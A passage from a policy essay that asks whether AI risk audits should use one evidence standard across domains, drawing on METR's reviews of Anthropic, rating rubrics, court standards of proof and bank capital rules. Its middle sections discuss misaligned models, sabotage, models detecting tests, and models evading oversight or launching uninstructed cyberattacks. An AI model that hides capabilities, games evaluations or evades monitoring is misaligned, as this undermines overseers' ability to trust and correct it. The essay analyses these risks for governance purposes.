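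The Office is also considering whether some risks need a different kind of evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, announces a workshop on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who get access much like an employee's over an extended period. One of its suggested questions is which systemic risks are best assessed this way. Loss of control is a good candidate, because much of the danger depends on how a company uses and monitors its models internally. An outside team can learn a good deal about a model's knowledge of biology without such access. Requiring embedded evaluators for only one risk would make the evidence rules differ between risks, but an auditor could defend this as the only way to reach the same confidence about that risk as about the others.

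### Twelve companies, one rubric

If one standard makes audits consistent, different raters using the same rubric should reach similar results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, applied one rubric to the frameworks of twelve companies. Staff at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, wrote 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. They scored each company on every criterion, using a seven-level scale from 0 to 100 per cent.

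The scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33, while Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

The study provides much less evidence about whether the scoring was consistent. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until disagreements were minimal. This is a sensible way to produce good scores, but it does not measure agreement, because no two people first scored the same material independently. Even a high rate of agreement would need careful interpretation, because two auditors who each passed 90 per cent of companies at random would agree 82 per cent of the time.

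Other rating projects offer a rough comparison. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Meta only 5 and Google DeepMind 20. According to the study, the scores differ because SaferAI assessed only the published frameworks, while other raters also considered evidence such as research and model cards. That explanation is plausible, so the different rankings are not evidence that competent raters disagree about the same evidence, but they do show how much a rating can depend on what the rater considers.

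The rubric is uniform across companies but only partly uniform across domains. Its suggested measure of the maximum risk a company will accept is economic damage in cyber and deaths in biology and chemistry. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining such limits. A rater can use the scores to compare how clearly two companies state their limits, but not to tell whether one company is equally cautious in two domains. The study also gives credit for having a threshold regardless of its level, so a company could score well with thresholds that were far too high.

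SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third with 24 per cent, write its framework. The study discloses this, and there is no sign that it affected the score, but general rules on independence are meant to control such relationships.

### Agreeing with Anthropic for different reasons

METR's reviews of Anthropic are closer to real audits, since METR saw material that the public did not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separately covers misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend), automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, it argues that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

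Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe had probably been low in July. But this was a best guess based mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

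Both reasons lead to the same conclusion today, but the difference matters for future models. Safeguards that work now may also keep a more capable model safe, whereas limited capabilities become a weaker reason with every generation, so the next model may not be safe. A year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had relied partly on limited capabilities when it agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

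Anthropic's confidence that hidden, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely is hard to audit, because an auditor can confirm each claim behind it and still disagree about what the claims establish together. Anthropic gives four narrower claims in support, and in two of them it concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". These two concern what Anthropic learned from deliberately training models to misbehave, and how it trained the models in question. Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. If models can often detect when they are being tested, Anthropic's good experience with earlier models and its alignment tests on the new ones both become less reassuring. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its report.

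An accountant in METR's position could not give reasonable assurance. If a figure is probably right but the evidence for it is insufficient, ISAE 3000 requires the accountant to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one. Someone who recorded only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would count the review as a pass. A standard for AI audits should therefore make auditors state separately, in every domain, whether they think the claim is true and whether the company's evidence is good enough to establish it.

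METR already draws this distinction in more than one domain. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Many of the tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic's judgement of its abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

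This is encouraging, but METR's access differed between the two reviews, which limits what they can show about consistency between domains. For the November review, METR had extensive non-public data in addition to the report. The October review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the October review, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. If METR had been harsher about misalignment than about automated research, outsiders could not have told whether the evidence was worse or METR had seen less of it.

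In a better test, two independent teams would assess the same model in two domains, using the same files and the same access, and each would report a verdict and a confidence level. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the idea that a uniform standard makes auditors agree remains plausible but unproven.

### Standards written one domain at a time

Detailed standards for AI evaluations have mostly started with a single domain. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, describes a similar pattern in safety benchmarks, where separate initiatives address specific systemic risks.

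One example is STREAM, a standard for reporting the results of dangerous capability tests. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and began with chemical and biological benchmarks, because governments have long studied the misuse of chemical and biological agents and because thresholds seemed more widely agreed there than in many other domains. Under STREAM, developers should explain the threat, how the test was built and graded, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model and a human comparison group performed, and what the developer concludes.

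*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations. They include common benchmarks for safeguards, separate reports for each way of offering a model, and special access for vetted researchers.

McCaslin and colleagues believe that extending STREAM to domains such as cyber and AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward. Manipulation and loss of control are harder cases. The table gives a judgement on whether the main requirements of both documents would carry over to these two domains.

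| Requirement | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Say which results would rule the capability in or out (STREAM) | Yes, once the developer has a threshold | Yes, but separately for what a model can do and what it tends to do |
| Report how far human graders agree (STREAM) | Yes, and it matters more, since graders may disagree about what counts as manipulation | Yes, where people judge transcripts for deception |
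| Describe how testers drew out the model's abilities (STREAM) | Yes | Partly, since heavy prompting reveals ability but not unprompted behaviour |
| Compare the model with people (STREAM) | Yes, ideally with professional persuaders | For long tasks, but hardly for evading oversight |
| Report how often safeguards block harmless requests (GovAI) | Yes, but speeches and advertisements make "harmless" hard to define | In a changed form, as false alarms from monitoring |
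| Test how easily people can bypass the safeguards (GovAI) | Yes | Only with a new test in which the model itself tries to evade them |
| Strengthen safeguards as capability rises within a tier (GovAI) | Not until there are tiers | Yes, where there are tiers |
| Give vetted researchers special access (GovAI) | For some research on persuasion | Mostly irrelevant, since the danger may not come from a user |

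Most of STREAM would carry over, because it governs what a developer reports and not how good the result must be. For the same reason, it could not create a uniform standard alone, since two developers could comply fully and still demand quite different levels of confidence before calling a model safe. But developers following STREAM would also report what evidence would overturn their conclusion and whether they registered those conditions in advance, which would make the difference much easier to see. GovAI's recommendations carry over less well, because safeguards against a malicious user serve a different purpose from safeguards against the model.

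Starting with biology would give developers a good standard they can use now, whereas a standard for all four risks might have to wait until somebody works out how to test for manipulation. But manipulation could then go without any standard for years, and a rule written for biology may rely on assumptions, such as a malicious user, that are false in other domains. A common reporting template with a separate annex for each domain would avoid most of this problem, since the template could apply to manipulation before its annex was ready.

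In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to turning safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, into fixed standards. They write that in industries such as nuclear power, the developer is supposed to argue from the particular system and its setting, and keep the argument up to date from design to retirement. Otherwise the safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only approves what the company already wanted to do. Yet their case study uses one method for two very different hazards, deceptive models and help with CBRN weapons. They object to auditors using the same checklist of tests everywhere, but an auditor could avoid that and still require the same degree of confidence for both hazards.

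## Civil courts: one standard of proof for grave and minor allegations

An auditor who wants the same degree of confidence about every hazard raises a question that judges have argued over for decades. In ordinary civil cases, English and Canadian courts decide disputed facts on the balance of probabilities: a judge accepts an allegation if it is more likely than not to be true. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some judges used to apply an intermediate standard when a civil case involved fraud or sexual abuse, but the highest courts of both countries rejected that practice in 2008. Their judgments contain a much fuller defence of a single standard than anyone seems to have written for AI.

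### Grave allegations and unlikely ones

The English debate grew largely out of child protection. In 1993 a girl told the police that her mother's partner had sexually abused her for years. A jury acquitted him, but the local council still asked a family judge to let it take three younger girls in the household into care. The judge thought there was a real possibility that the girl's account was true, but he could not be sure of it to the "requisite high standard of proof". The council appealed as far as the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, which rejected the appeal by three votes to two in *In re H. and Others (Minors)* (1996), usually known as *Re H*.

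Lord Nicholls, who gave the main judgment, held that the balance of probabilities applies however grave the allegation. But he added that the more serious an allegation is, the less likely it is to be true, and so the stronger the evidence for it should be. For example, a stepfather is less likely to have repeatedly raped his stepdaughter than to have lost his temper and slapped her. Lord Nicholls said this did not raise the standard of proof, because the improbability of an event is part of what the judge weighs in deciding whether it happened.

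A numerical example makes the distinction clearer. Suppose an accountant has lost a client's money. Before hearing the evidence, a judge thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the accountant was careless and a 2 per cent chance that the accountant stole it. The client then produces evidence that is ten times as likely to exist if the allegation is true as if it is false. (The numbers are invented, and the table treats the two allegations as separate cases.)

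| Allegation | Probability before the evidence | Probability after the evidence | Strength of evidence needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | 20% | 71% | More than 4 times as likely if true |
| Theft | 2% | 17% | More than 49 times as likely if true |

The same evidence proves carelessness but not theft, although the judge uses the same 50 per cent threshold for both. If the judge insisted on being 80 per cent sure of theft, the evidence would have to be at least 196 times more likely if the allegation were true than if it were false. The higher threshold might be justified if wrongly branding someone a thief is much worse than letting a thief keep the money. The rarity of theft can't justify it, because the starting probability of 2 per cent already accounts for that.

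Lord Nicholls also considered a third standard, between the civil and criminal ones, that would rise with the gravity of the allegation and its consequences. He saw its attraction but doubted that it would add much and thought it risked "confusion and uncertainty".

Lord Lloyd, who dissented on other grounds, wanted to go further and drop the phrase about stronger evidence altogether, because he thought it could become a formula and mislead people. He added that a standard that rose with the gravity of the allegation would have a "bizarre result" in child protection, since the worse the injury a child faced, the harder it would be for the council to step in. The same argument supports tailoring the standard of evidence in biology, where a false negative does the most damage. In most civil cases, taking consequences into account means raising the standard, because people think of the harm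 to a person wrongly found to have done something terrible, but for a dangerous AI model it would more often mean lowering it.

### Why the courts settled on one standard

Lord Lloyd was right about the formula in *Re H*. In 2003 a minister told Parliament that it required "a higher standard of evidence" for serious allegations but left the civil standard unaffected (Hansard, 2003). A lawyer might follow that, but a social worker could reasonably think the standard had gone up. Maclean and Hall, who both worked for Cafcass, a body that looks after children's interests in family courts, report in *The standard of proof in children cases* that people in the field generally thought so. Garden Court Chambers' *Important House of Lords Case on Standard of Proof in Care Proceedings* explains that Cafcass asked the Lords to abandon the principle because it had raised the standard by accident.

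In *In re B (Children)*, decided by the House of Lords in June 2008, Baroness Hale held that neither the seriousness of the allegation nor the seriousness of the consequences should affect the standard of proof. She also rejected the link Lord Nicholls had made between an allegation's seriousness and its improbability, finding "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability".

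Baroness Hale's example builds on an earlier one by Lord Hoffmann, which a New Zealand legal blog quotes in *Lioness or Alsatian?* (2008). Lord Hoffmann had observed that it takes better evidence to show that an animal in Regent's Park is a lioness than that it is an Alsatian. Baroness Hale replied that this depends on where the animal is. Next to the zoo's open lion enclosure, a lion may be more likely than a dog. The lion is equally dangerous in both places, and only the prior probability differs.

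How much harm an ability could do has little bearing on how likely a given AI model is to have it. Developers could easily make the mistake that Baroness Hale corrected, by arguing that helping a novice to cause an epidemic is such an extraordinary ability that only extraordinary evidence could establish it. If the previous model fell just short of that ability and the new one is much more capable, the prior probability that the new one has it may be quite high.

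Four months later the Supreme Court of Canada reached the same conclusion in *F.H. v. McDougall*. York University's *Only One Civil Standard of Proof* (2008) describes how British and Canadian judges had responded to grave allegations by asking for a higher probability, clearer evidence or closer scrutiny. Code, in *Cases Considered*, traces the Canadian uncertainty back 50 years. In *McDougall* a former pupil of a residential school claimed that a supervisor had sexually assaulted him in the 1960s. The trial judge believed him despite inconsistencies in his evidence. An appeal court overturned most of her decision, ruling that she had not examined the inconsistencies as closely as such a serious allegation required, but the Supreme Court restored her decision.

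*Standard of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Neyers, 2008) reproduces Justice Rothstein's reasons for applying one standard to grave and minor allegations. One is that decision-makers can understand "51% probability" but not 60 or 70 per cent. Another is that it would be incongruous for a judge to find that something probably happened but treat it as not having happened because the probability fell short of some unspecified higher level. Rothstein also thought that asking for special care in serious cases implies that judges may be less careful in others.

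The incongruity is less of a problem for AI models, because a court that finds an assault proved is saying that it happened, whereas a developer that rates a model High may only be saying that it has decided to add safeguards. OpenAI could, without contradiction, believe that GPT-5 probably could not help a novice make a weapon and still treat it as though it could.

Other judges were more willing to let the level of scrutiny vary. LCCSA's *In the Matter of D* (2008) summarises a case that the Lords decided on the same day as *Re B*. In that case they called the civil standard "finite and unvarying" but accepted that a tribunal might sometimes have to examine the facts more critically or anxiously. *Our ethos is different from yours* (2008), from the same New Zealand blog, contrasts *McDougall* with a decision a few months earlier in which most of New Zealand's Supreme Court kept a more flexible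 approach. So judges with similar legal training did not all agree on the same question in the same year.

### One death, two standards

A better reason for a single standard is that using two can produce inconsistent findings. The clearest example comes from the inquest into the death of James Maughan, who died in an English prison in 2016. The coroner decided that the jury could not be sure beyond reasonable doubt that Maughan had meant to kill himself, so it could not return a verdict of suicide. But the coroner let the jury describe the circumstances on the balance of probabilities. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary of the case, the jury then found that Maughan had probably intended to take his own life. It had therefore found every element of suicide on the same evidence, but could not return that verdict.

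In *R (on the application of Maughan) v HM Senior Coroner for Oxfordshire* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held by three to two that the balance of probabilities applies to every conclusion at an inquest, including suicide and unlawful killing. Lady Arden called a system that mixed standards within a single inquest "internally inconsistent and unprincipled". She also argued that the criminal standard probably caused officials to undercount suicides. When a jury could not be sure that a death was suicide, the coroner might have to record an "open" conclusion, and researchers had to guess how many of those deaths were suicides. More accurate figures could show where people need more care.

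Deaths were reclassified into a residual category because the standard for the right category was too high, and no one had to act in bad faith for this to happen. Something similar could happen with uninstructed cyberattacks by AI systems, which fall under both cyber offence and loss of control. If loss of control required stronger evidence, a company could correctly report in its cyber chapter that a model had probably acted on its own initiative, and correctly decline to make the same finding in its loss-of-control chapter. Anyone counting loss-of-control incidents would then get too low a number. A single standard for deciding what the model did would prevent this.

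Lord Kerr, dissenting, saw nothing odd in the two standards, because a verdict of suicide or unlawful killing is a "solemn pronouncement", whereas a narrative recounts the evidence. He argued mainly that the official form for recording verdicts made the criminal standard binding. He also listed civil orders, such as bans on attending football matches, for which judges had required something close to criminal proof because the consequences were so serious.

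For unlawful killing, the majority had to consider the person whom the verdict might implicate. Lady Arden answered that an inquest cannot name anyone as criminally liable, that a narrative verdict could do the same damage, and that the coroner can adjourn if a prosecution seems likely. She would therefore protect the person through procedure, without changing the standard of proof, much as vetted access to a restricted AI model protects legitimate users without changing the standard of evidence for the restriction.

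### The American middle standard and Kaplow's objection

American courts have a middle standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, and the US Supreme Court has defended it with reasoning that the British and Canadian judges rejected. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a mother had asked a court to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Supreme Court held that the ordinary civil standard was too low, because being locked up by mistake would harm the son much more than a mistaken release would harm the state. But it did not require the criminal standard, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone was mentally ill and likely to be dangerous.

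Both halves of this reasoning apply to AI. The first half is the error-cost formula in words. If wrongly committing someone is three times as bad as wrongly releasing them, the threshold should be 75 per cent. The second half is a warning against setting a standard that the available evidence can never meet. Requiring developers to conclusively rule out a capability carries the same risk.

British and Canadian courts also tailor their standards of proof. They require much more proof for a criminal conviction than for an award of damages, usually on the grounds that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. But they rejected a sliding scale within civil cases. Their example therefore supports having a few standards with well-known names at least as well as it supports having only one.

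Louis Kaplow, a legal economist, made a more radical objection in "Burden of Proof" (2012). He argued that courts should require whatever amount of evidence does society the most good, given how people will react to the requirement, rather than aim at a fixed probability such as 50 or 90 per cent. A lower requirement deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones that could look harmful in court. For example, a surgeon might avoid a risky but useful operation. The balance between these effects, and so the best requirement, depends on the kind of act, the size of the penalties and how hard the authorities look for offenders.

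Applied to AI, this means considering how the standard of evidence affects what developers do before anyone assesses a model. If regulators acted on weak evidence in biology, developers might add safeguards earlier, but they might also stop building models for vaccine research. Kaplow's approach requires a lot of information. A judge hearing one case cannot know how many surgeons a ruling will deter. A regulator writing rules for a whole industry is in a better position, but would still have to predict how a few companies will respond to untried rules.

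### How people apply the words

The Supreme Court conceded in *Addington* that it knew of no directly relevant studies of how jurors understand the different standards. Some of the best evidence came later, in "Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof" (1985), for which Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton gave mock jurors a civil case and one of the three American standards. Some jurors received the standard in its usual legal wording, and others received it as a figure of 51, 71 or 91 per cent. Jurors given figures found for the plaintiff less often as the standard rose, but the standard had no reliable effect on jurors given the legal wording.

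An earlier survey, Rita Simon and Linda Mahan's "Quantifying Burdens of Proof" (1971), suggests that people also misunderstand the lowest standard. Jurors put the ordinary civil standard at roughly 75 per cent, well above judges' answers.

Judges disagree about how much certainty the higher standards of proof require. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein reported a poll of ten judges in one federal court in New York. All ten put the ordinary civil standard at 50 per cent or just above. Those who gave a number for the higher standards put clear and convincing evidence at 60 to 75 per cent and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 76 to 95 per cent. One judge's threshold for clear and convincing evidence, at 75 per cent, was almost the same as another's for proof beyond reasonable doubt, at 76.

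These results support the complaint in *Re H* and *McDougall* that a middle standard is hard to define in words. But they count against Rothstein's claim that people can't understand 60 or 70 per cent, since the mock jurors responded to 71 per cent much as they should. The studies are small and old, and a juror who responds to a number may still be bad at judging probabilities. Still, the results suggest that a regulator could use several standards without much confusion if it wrote them as numbers, and that even a single standard is unlikely to produce consistent verdicts if it is only a phrase like Microsoft's "strong confidence".

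### From past events to future dangers

Most of these cases depended on whether something had happened. A capability finding depends partly on facts of that kind, such as whether a model completed an attack without hints, but it is also a prediction about what people could do with the model. *Re H* also involved a prediction, because the council had to show that the younger girls were "likely to suffer significant harm". Lord Nicholls read "likely" to mean a real possibility that a court cannot sensibly ignore given the nature and gravity of the feared harm. He therefore let gravity affect how much future risk was enough, although he had refused to vary the standard of proof for past events according to their gravity.

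An AI regulator could follow civil courts by requiring the same standard of proof for test results in every domain, but acting on a lower probability of danger in biology than in cyber. Jeffrey and Levi suggested a similar approach in their objections to Rudner.

The regulator should be more careful about copying how *Re H* treated doubtful facts. The majority held that a prediction must rest on proved facts, and that an unproved allegation must be disregarded. In a speech reposted by Stop Injustice Now (2008), Lord Hoffmann later compared this to a binary system in which a fact either happened or did not, and the court gives it a value of 0 if the party with the burden of proof fails to prove it. Lord Lloyd objected that a court might hear three or four credible worries about a child, find none of them proved, and be powerless to act. If a regulator receives four independent reports that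 a model has helped someone towards a weapon, each with a 40 per cent chance of being true, no single report is more likely true than not, but the chance that at least one is true is 87 per cent.

The rule would also stop suspicion in one case from counting as evidence in the next. In the UK Supreme Court's *S-B (Children)* (2009), a judge thought it 60 per cent likely that a father had injured his baby and 40 per cent likely that the mother had. The judge then approved the adoption of a younger brother too, because there was a real possibility that the mother was responsible. The Supreme Court ordered a new hearing, partly because the judge had applied too high a standard to the injury and partly because a mere possibility about one child could not support a prediction about another. Such a rule would be reckless for AI models, because a developer that cannot rule out that one model is dangerous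 has good reason to be suspicious of its more capable successor.

Lord Nicholls had good reason to be strict in family cases, because if unproved allegations were enough, parents would have to disprove them to keep their children. A developer has a much weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt, because it chose to build the model, holds most of the evidence and can run more tests.

Errors also harm different people. When a civil court gets a debt wrong, the loss falls mainly on one of the two parties, who can appeal. A false negative in a biological risk assessment could harm a great many people who had no part in it, and an appeal could not reverse that harm. A regulator that borrowed the civil standard and put the burden on whoever alleged the danger would have to clear a model with a 40 per cent chance of being able to help cause an epidemic. A single confidence level for AI would therefore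 have to differ from the courts', and the judges' reasons for having only one standard don't help to choose it.

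## Bank assets moved between two rulebooks

Since 1996, the same bond has been able to fall under either of two sets of bank rules, which may require very different amounts of capital. For years banks largely decided which set applied, so they could sometimes reduce the capital they needed by reclassifying a bond. Civil courts prevent the equivalent move by applying one standard of proof to every allegation, however it is described. Banking is the best-documented case of reclassification, and it shows how regulators can try to prevent it without adopting a single standard.

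### The same bond in two books

A bank's capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators require more capital for riskier assets. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, sets the international rules, which divide a bank's assets between two books. The trading book is for assets the bank plans to sell soon or holds to profit from short-term price changes. The banking book is for everything else, such as mortgages and business loans.

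Regulators had a sensible reason to treat the two books differently. A bank that plans to sell a bond next week mainly risks a fall in its price before then, while a bank that keeps the bond for years mainly risks the borrower failing to repay. Trading-book capital depended mainly on the loss a bank expected to exceed in only 1 per cent of ten-day periods, according to *The prudential regime for trading activities* (2010), a paper by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) gives the banking-book standard for losses from default as 99.9 per cent confidence over a year.

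Suppose a company has a 1 per cent chance of defaulting on its bond within a year, which is about 0.04 per cent over ten trading days. A ten-day measure with 99 per cent confidence excludes any loss with a probability below 1 per cent, so it excludes the default, but a one-year measure with 99.9 per cent confidence has to include it. The company is equally likely to default whichever book holds the bond, but the bank would need capital against that default in only one of them. Real requirements covered whole portfolios and had additional parts.

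These were tailored standards, with a different confidence level in each book. They depended on the assumption that a bank could sell its trading assets within ten days, which proved false in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. Banks had to keep many of these assets for much longer than expected and lost heavily on them.

The boundary between the books depended on whether the bank intended to trade an asset. The FSA observed that firms had been able to show this intention for a wide range of assets when markets were rising. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) adds that banks could move assets between the books to lower their capital requirements, and that they built up large holdings of credit products in their trading books with too little capital behind them.

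Some of these moves were honest, since a bank could intend to sell a bond and then find no buyer. AI developers face a similarly unclear choice when they classify cyberattacks that an AI system launches without being asked. A regulator would find it hard to prove that a developer had chosen a category for its weaker standard of evidence.

### The accounting change of October 2008

The best figures on reclassification come from a related boundary in accounting. Banks record some assets at fair value, roughly what they would fetch today, and others at amortised cost, roughly what the bank paid less repayments. If the market price of an asset recorded at cost falls, the bank does not have to report a loss unless it judges the asset impaired. Regulators often start from a bank's accounts when they calculate its capital, so moving a falling asset from fair value to cost could increase the bank's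 reported capital without bringing in any money.

On 13 October 2008 the International Accounting Standards Board amended IAS 39, its standard on financial instruments, to allow such moves. Brüggemann (2011), in *The economic consequences of fair value reclassifications under IFRS*, notes that the board skipped its normal procedure to do this. It was responding to a request from European leaders and finance ministers. Until the end of the month, banks could also backdate a move. If a bond had fallen from €100 million in the summer to €80 million, the bank could put it back in the accounts at €100 million.

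The largest study is Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske's *Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis* (2023), which covers 302 listed banks in 39 countries. In the 2008 financial year 124 of the banks moved assets, and 82 of those gained regulatory capital by doing so. The gains totalled about €19.1 billion, or 9 per cent of what the banks obtained from all the measures in the study, compared with €107.8 billion from government support. The median gain among the 82 banks was just 0.09 per cent of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are), but a few gained more than one percentage point.

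The share that used the option differs in other samples. Fiechter (2011), in *Reclassification of Financial Assets under IAS 39*, found that about a third of 219 European banks used it extensively, and that the average amount moved was 3.9 per cent of total assets. In Sweden, five of the eight banks the regulator investigated had used it by the third quarter of 2008, according to Finansinspektionen's *Reclassification of financial assets*. Among large companies reviewed by European securities regulators, the share rose from 36 per cent in the third quarter to 68 per cent in the annual accounts (IAS Plus' *CESR's report on reclassification of financial instruments*).

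Bischof and colleagues estimate that banks with below-median capital buffers were about 20 percentage points more likely to reclassify assets than banks above the median. Banks with small buffers may have been trying to increase their capital, but weak banks also had poor profits to improve, so this difference alone does not prove it. In some countries, though, regulators already left unrealised gains and losses on certain assets out of capital, so banks there had less capital to gain, or none, by moving those assets. Among banks that reclassified anything, those in such countries were 17 to 26 percentage points less likely to move the assets concerned.

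This is the most useful finding for AI regulators, because it suggests they can reduce relabelling by removing the reward for it, even if they keep separate categories. Some relabelling would probably continue, since 42 banks moved assets without gaining any capital.

The option to backdate also seems to have mattered a lot. In 2009, when banks could no longer use hindsight, only eight of the 302 gained capital by reclassifying, and the total gain fell to about €0.5 billion. An AI developer that chooses a category after seeing its test results has the same advantage as a bank in October 2008, because it knows which choice will help it. A regulator could remove much of this advantage by requiring developers to assign each test and scenario to a domain before running it.

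Politicians had asked for the change and the accounting board had allowed it, so the banks were not evading the rules. A regulator under pressure could also relax a single standard. But many companies did not make it easy for outsiders to see what they had done. The European review found that 40 per cent of the companies it analysed left out a required figure for the gain or loss on the assets before they moved them. Investors still had some idea of what was happening. Share prices fell by about 1 per cent relative to the market when banks announced reclassifications, although the statistical evidence for this fall is weak.

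### The Basel Committee's repair

After the crisis, regulators considered getting rid of the two books. The FSA argued in 2010 that an artificial boundary should not lead to different capital requirements for similar assets, and listed "uniform capital standards" as one of four possible systems. Its 2011 follow-up, also called *The prudential regime for trading activities*, reports that most respondents wanted more coherent rules but that respondents disagreed about what to do with the boundary. In 2013 the Basel Committee decided to keep both books and make it harder to move assets between them. It preferred a boundary that matched how banks managed their risks, as did most commenters on its plans.

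The Basel Committee's *Boundary between the banking book and the trading book* contains the resulting rules. Banks must still sort assets by purpose, but three lists now limit their discretion:

| List | Examples | Can the bank choose the other book? |
|---|---|---|
| Must be in the trading book | Securities the bank expects to buy as an underwriter; positions that would leave the banking book betting against a company's shares or credit | No |
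| Must be in the banking book | Unlisted shares; direct property holdings; loans to households and small businesses | No |
| Presumed to be in the trading book | Listed shares; assets from market-making | Only with evidence and the supervisor's approval |

The presumptive list puts the burden of proof on the bank. A bank that wants to keep listed shares in the banking book has to show that it does not hold them for trading. If the supervisor is not convinced, the shares go in the trading book. Supervisors can also question how a bank has classified other assets and order it to move them.

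After the initial choice, a bank may move an asset from one rulebook to the other only in extraordinary circumstances, such as the permanent closure of a trading desk. A fall in the market or a change of mind about trading is not enough. The bank's senior managers and its supervisor must approve the move. The bank must also disclose it publicly and usually cannot reverse it.

The Committee also removed the reward for switching. Suppose an asset requires €10 million of capital in one book and €6 million in the other. If the bank gets permission to move it to the book with the lower requirement, it must hold the €6 million plus a surcharge of €4 million. If it moves the asset the other way, it must hold €10 million, with no surcharge. At the time of a switch, the bank must therefore always hold the higher of the two amounts. But it does not recalculate the surcharge later, so if the requirement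 in the old book would have risen to €15 million, the bank still holds only €10 million. The surcharge also does not apply to the initial choice of book, which is why the lists are needed too.

Some assets are on more than one list. For instance, a hedge fund stake that a bank holds as a market-maker is on both the list of assets presumed to belong in the trading book and the list of those that must go in the banking book. In 2019 the Committee clarified which list has priority, and under the current rules the mandatory banking-book list overrides the presumption. The asset does not necessarily go in the book that requires more capital.

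The Committee kept two standards but made them more alike. It proposed to set trading-book capital for default risk at 99.9 per cent confidence over one year, as in the banking book. A bank then has less to gain from putting a bond in the wrong book. Supporters of a uniform standard can fairly point out that the Committee did not rely on its boundary rules alone, and chose a common confidence level for the risk both books shared.

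A common confidence level would not have been enough either. The FSA cites an analysis of how six large institutions valued the supposedly safest slices of complex bundles of debt at the end of 2007. The highest and lowest valuations differed by more than the maximum capital requirement for such an asset. The bundles differed, but the FSA did not think this could explain such a large gap. Differences in how AI developers count refusals could cause the same problem.

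It is too early to say how well the repair works, especially in Europe. The European Union has postponed the new market-risk rules to 2027, and in June 2026 the Commission adopted further temporary relief. EBA's *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on the application of the provisions* (2026) advises national supervisors that, if this relief takes effect, they should not prioritise enforcing the new boundary until as late as the end of 2029. One reason is that many banks would otherwise have to apply the old and new boundaries at once, which would be complicated and expensive. *ISDA IIF Response to ECs Consultation on the Market Risk Prudential Framework*, by the industry bodies ISDA and IIF, lists Canada, Japan, China, Hong Kong and Singapore as having gone ahead with the rules. Policing a boundary evidently takes a lot of work, much of which would be unnecessary with a single standard.

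### How much relabelling is too much

Enough relabelling would make tailored standards worse than a single one. We can estimate roughly how much that might be with the invented cost ratios from the start, 99 to 1 in biology and 4 to 1 in cyber, which give thresholds of 1 per cent and 20 per cent.

Suppose a regulator assesses equal numbers of biology and cyber cases, and that the probability of danger, p, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both domains. With a threshold of t, the regulator clears every model for which p is below t and treats the rest as dangerous. Averaged over all cases in the domain, the expected loss is

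(C_FN t² + C_FP (1 − t)²) / 2.

With tailored thresholds this comes to 0.495 in biology and 0.400 in cyber, or 0.895 for one case of each kind. The best single threshold, the value of t that minimises the sum for the two domains, is 2/105, or about 1.9 per cent.

| Rule | Loss in biology | Loss in cyber | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored thresholds of 1% and 20%, with no relabelling | 0.495 | 0.400 | 0.895 |
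| Single threshold of 1.9% | 0.499 | 0.482 | 0.981 |
| Tailored thresholds, with every biology case relabelled as cyber | 2.300 | 0.400 | 2.700 |

Nearly all the benefit of tailoring the threshold comes from cyber, where the regulator can clear more models that are probably harmless. In biology, the tailored threshold does only slightly better than the single one. Biology also carries nearly all the danger of relabelling.

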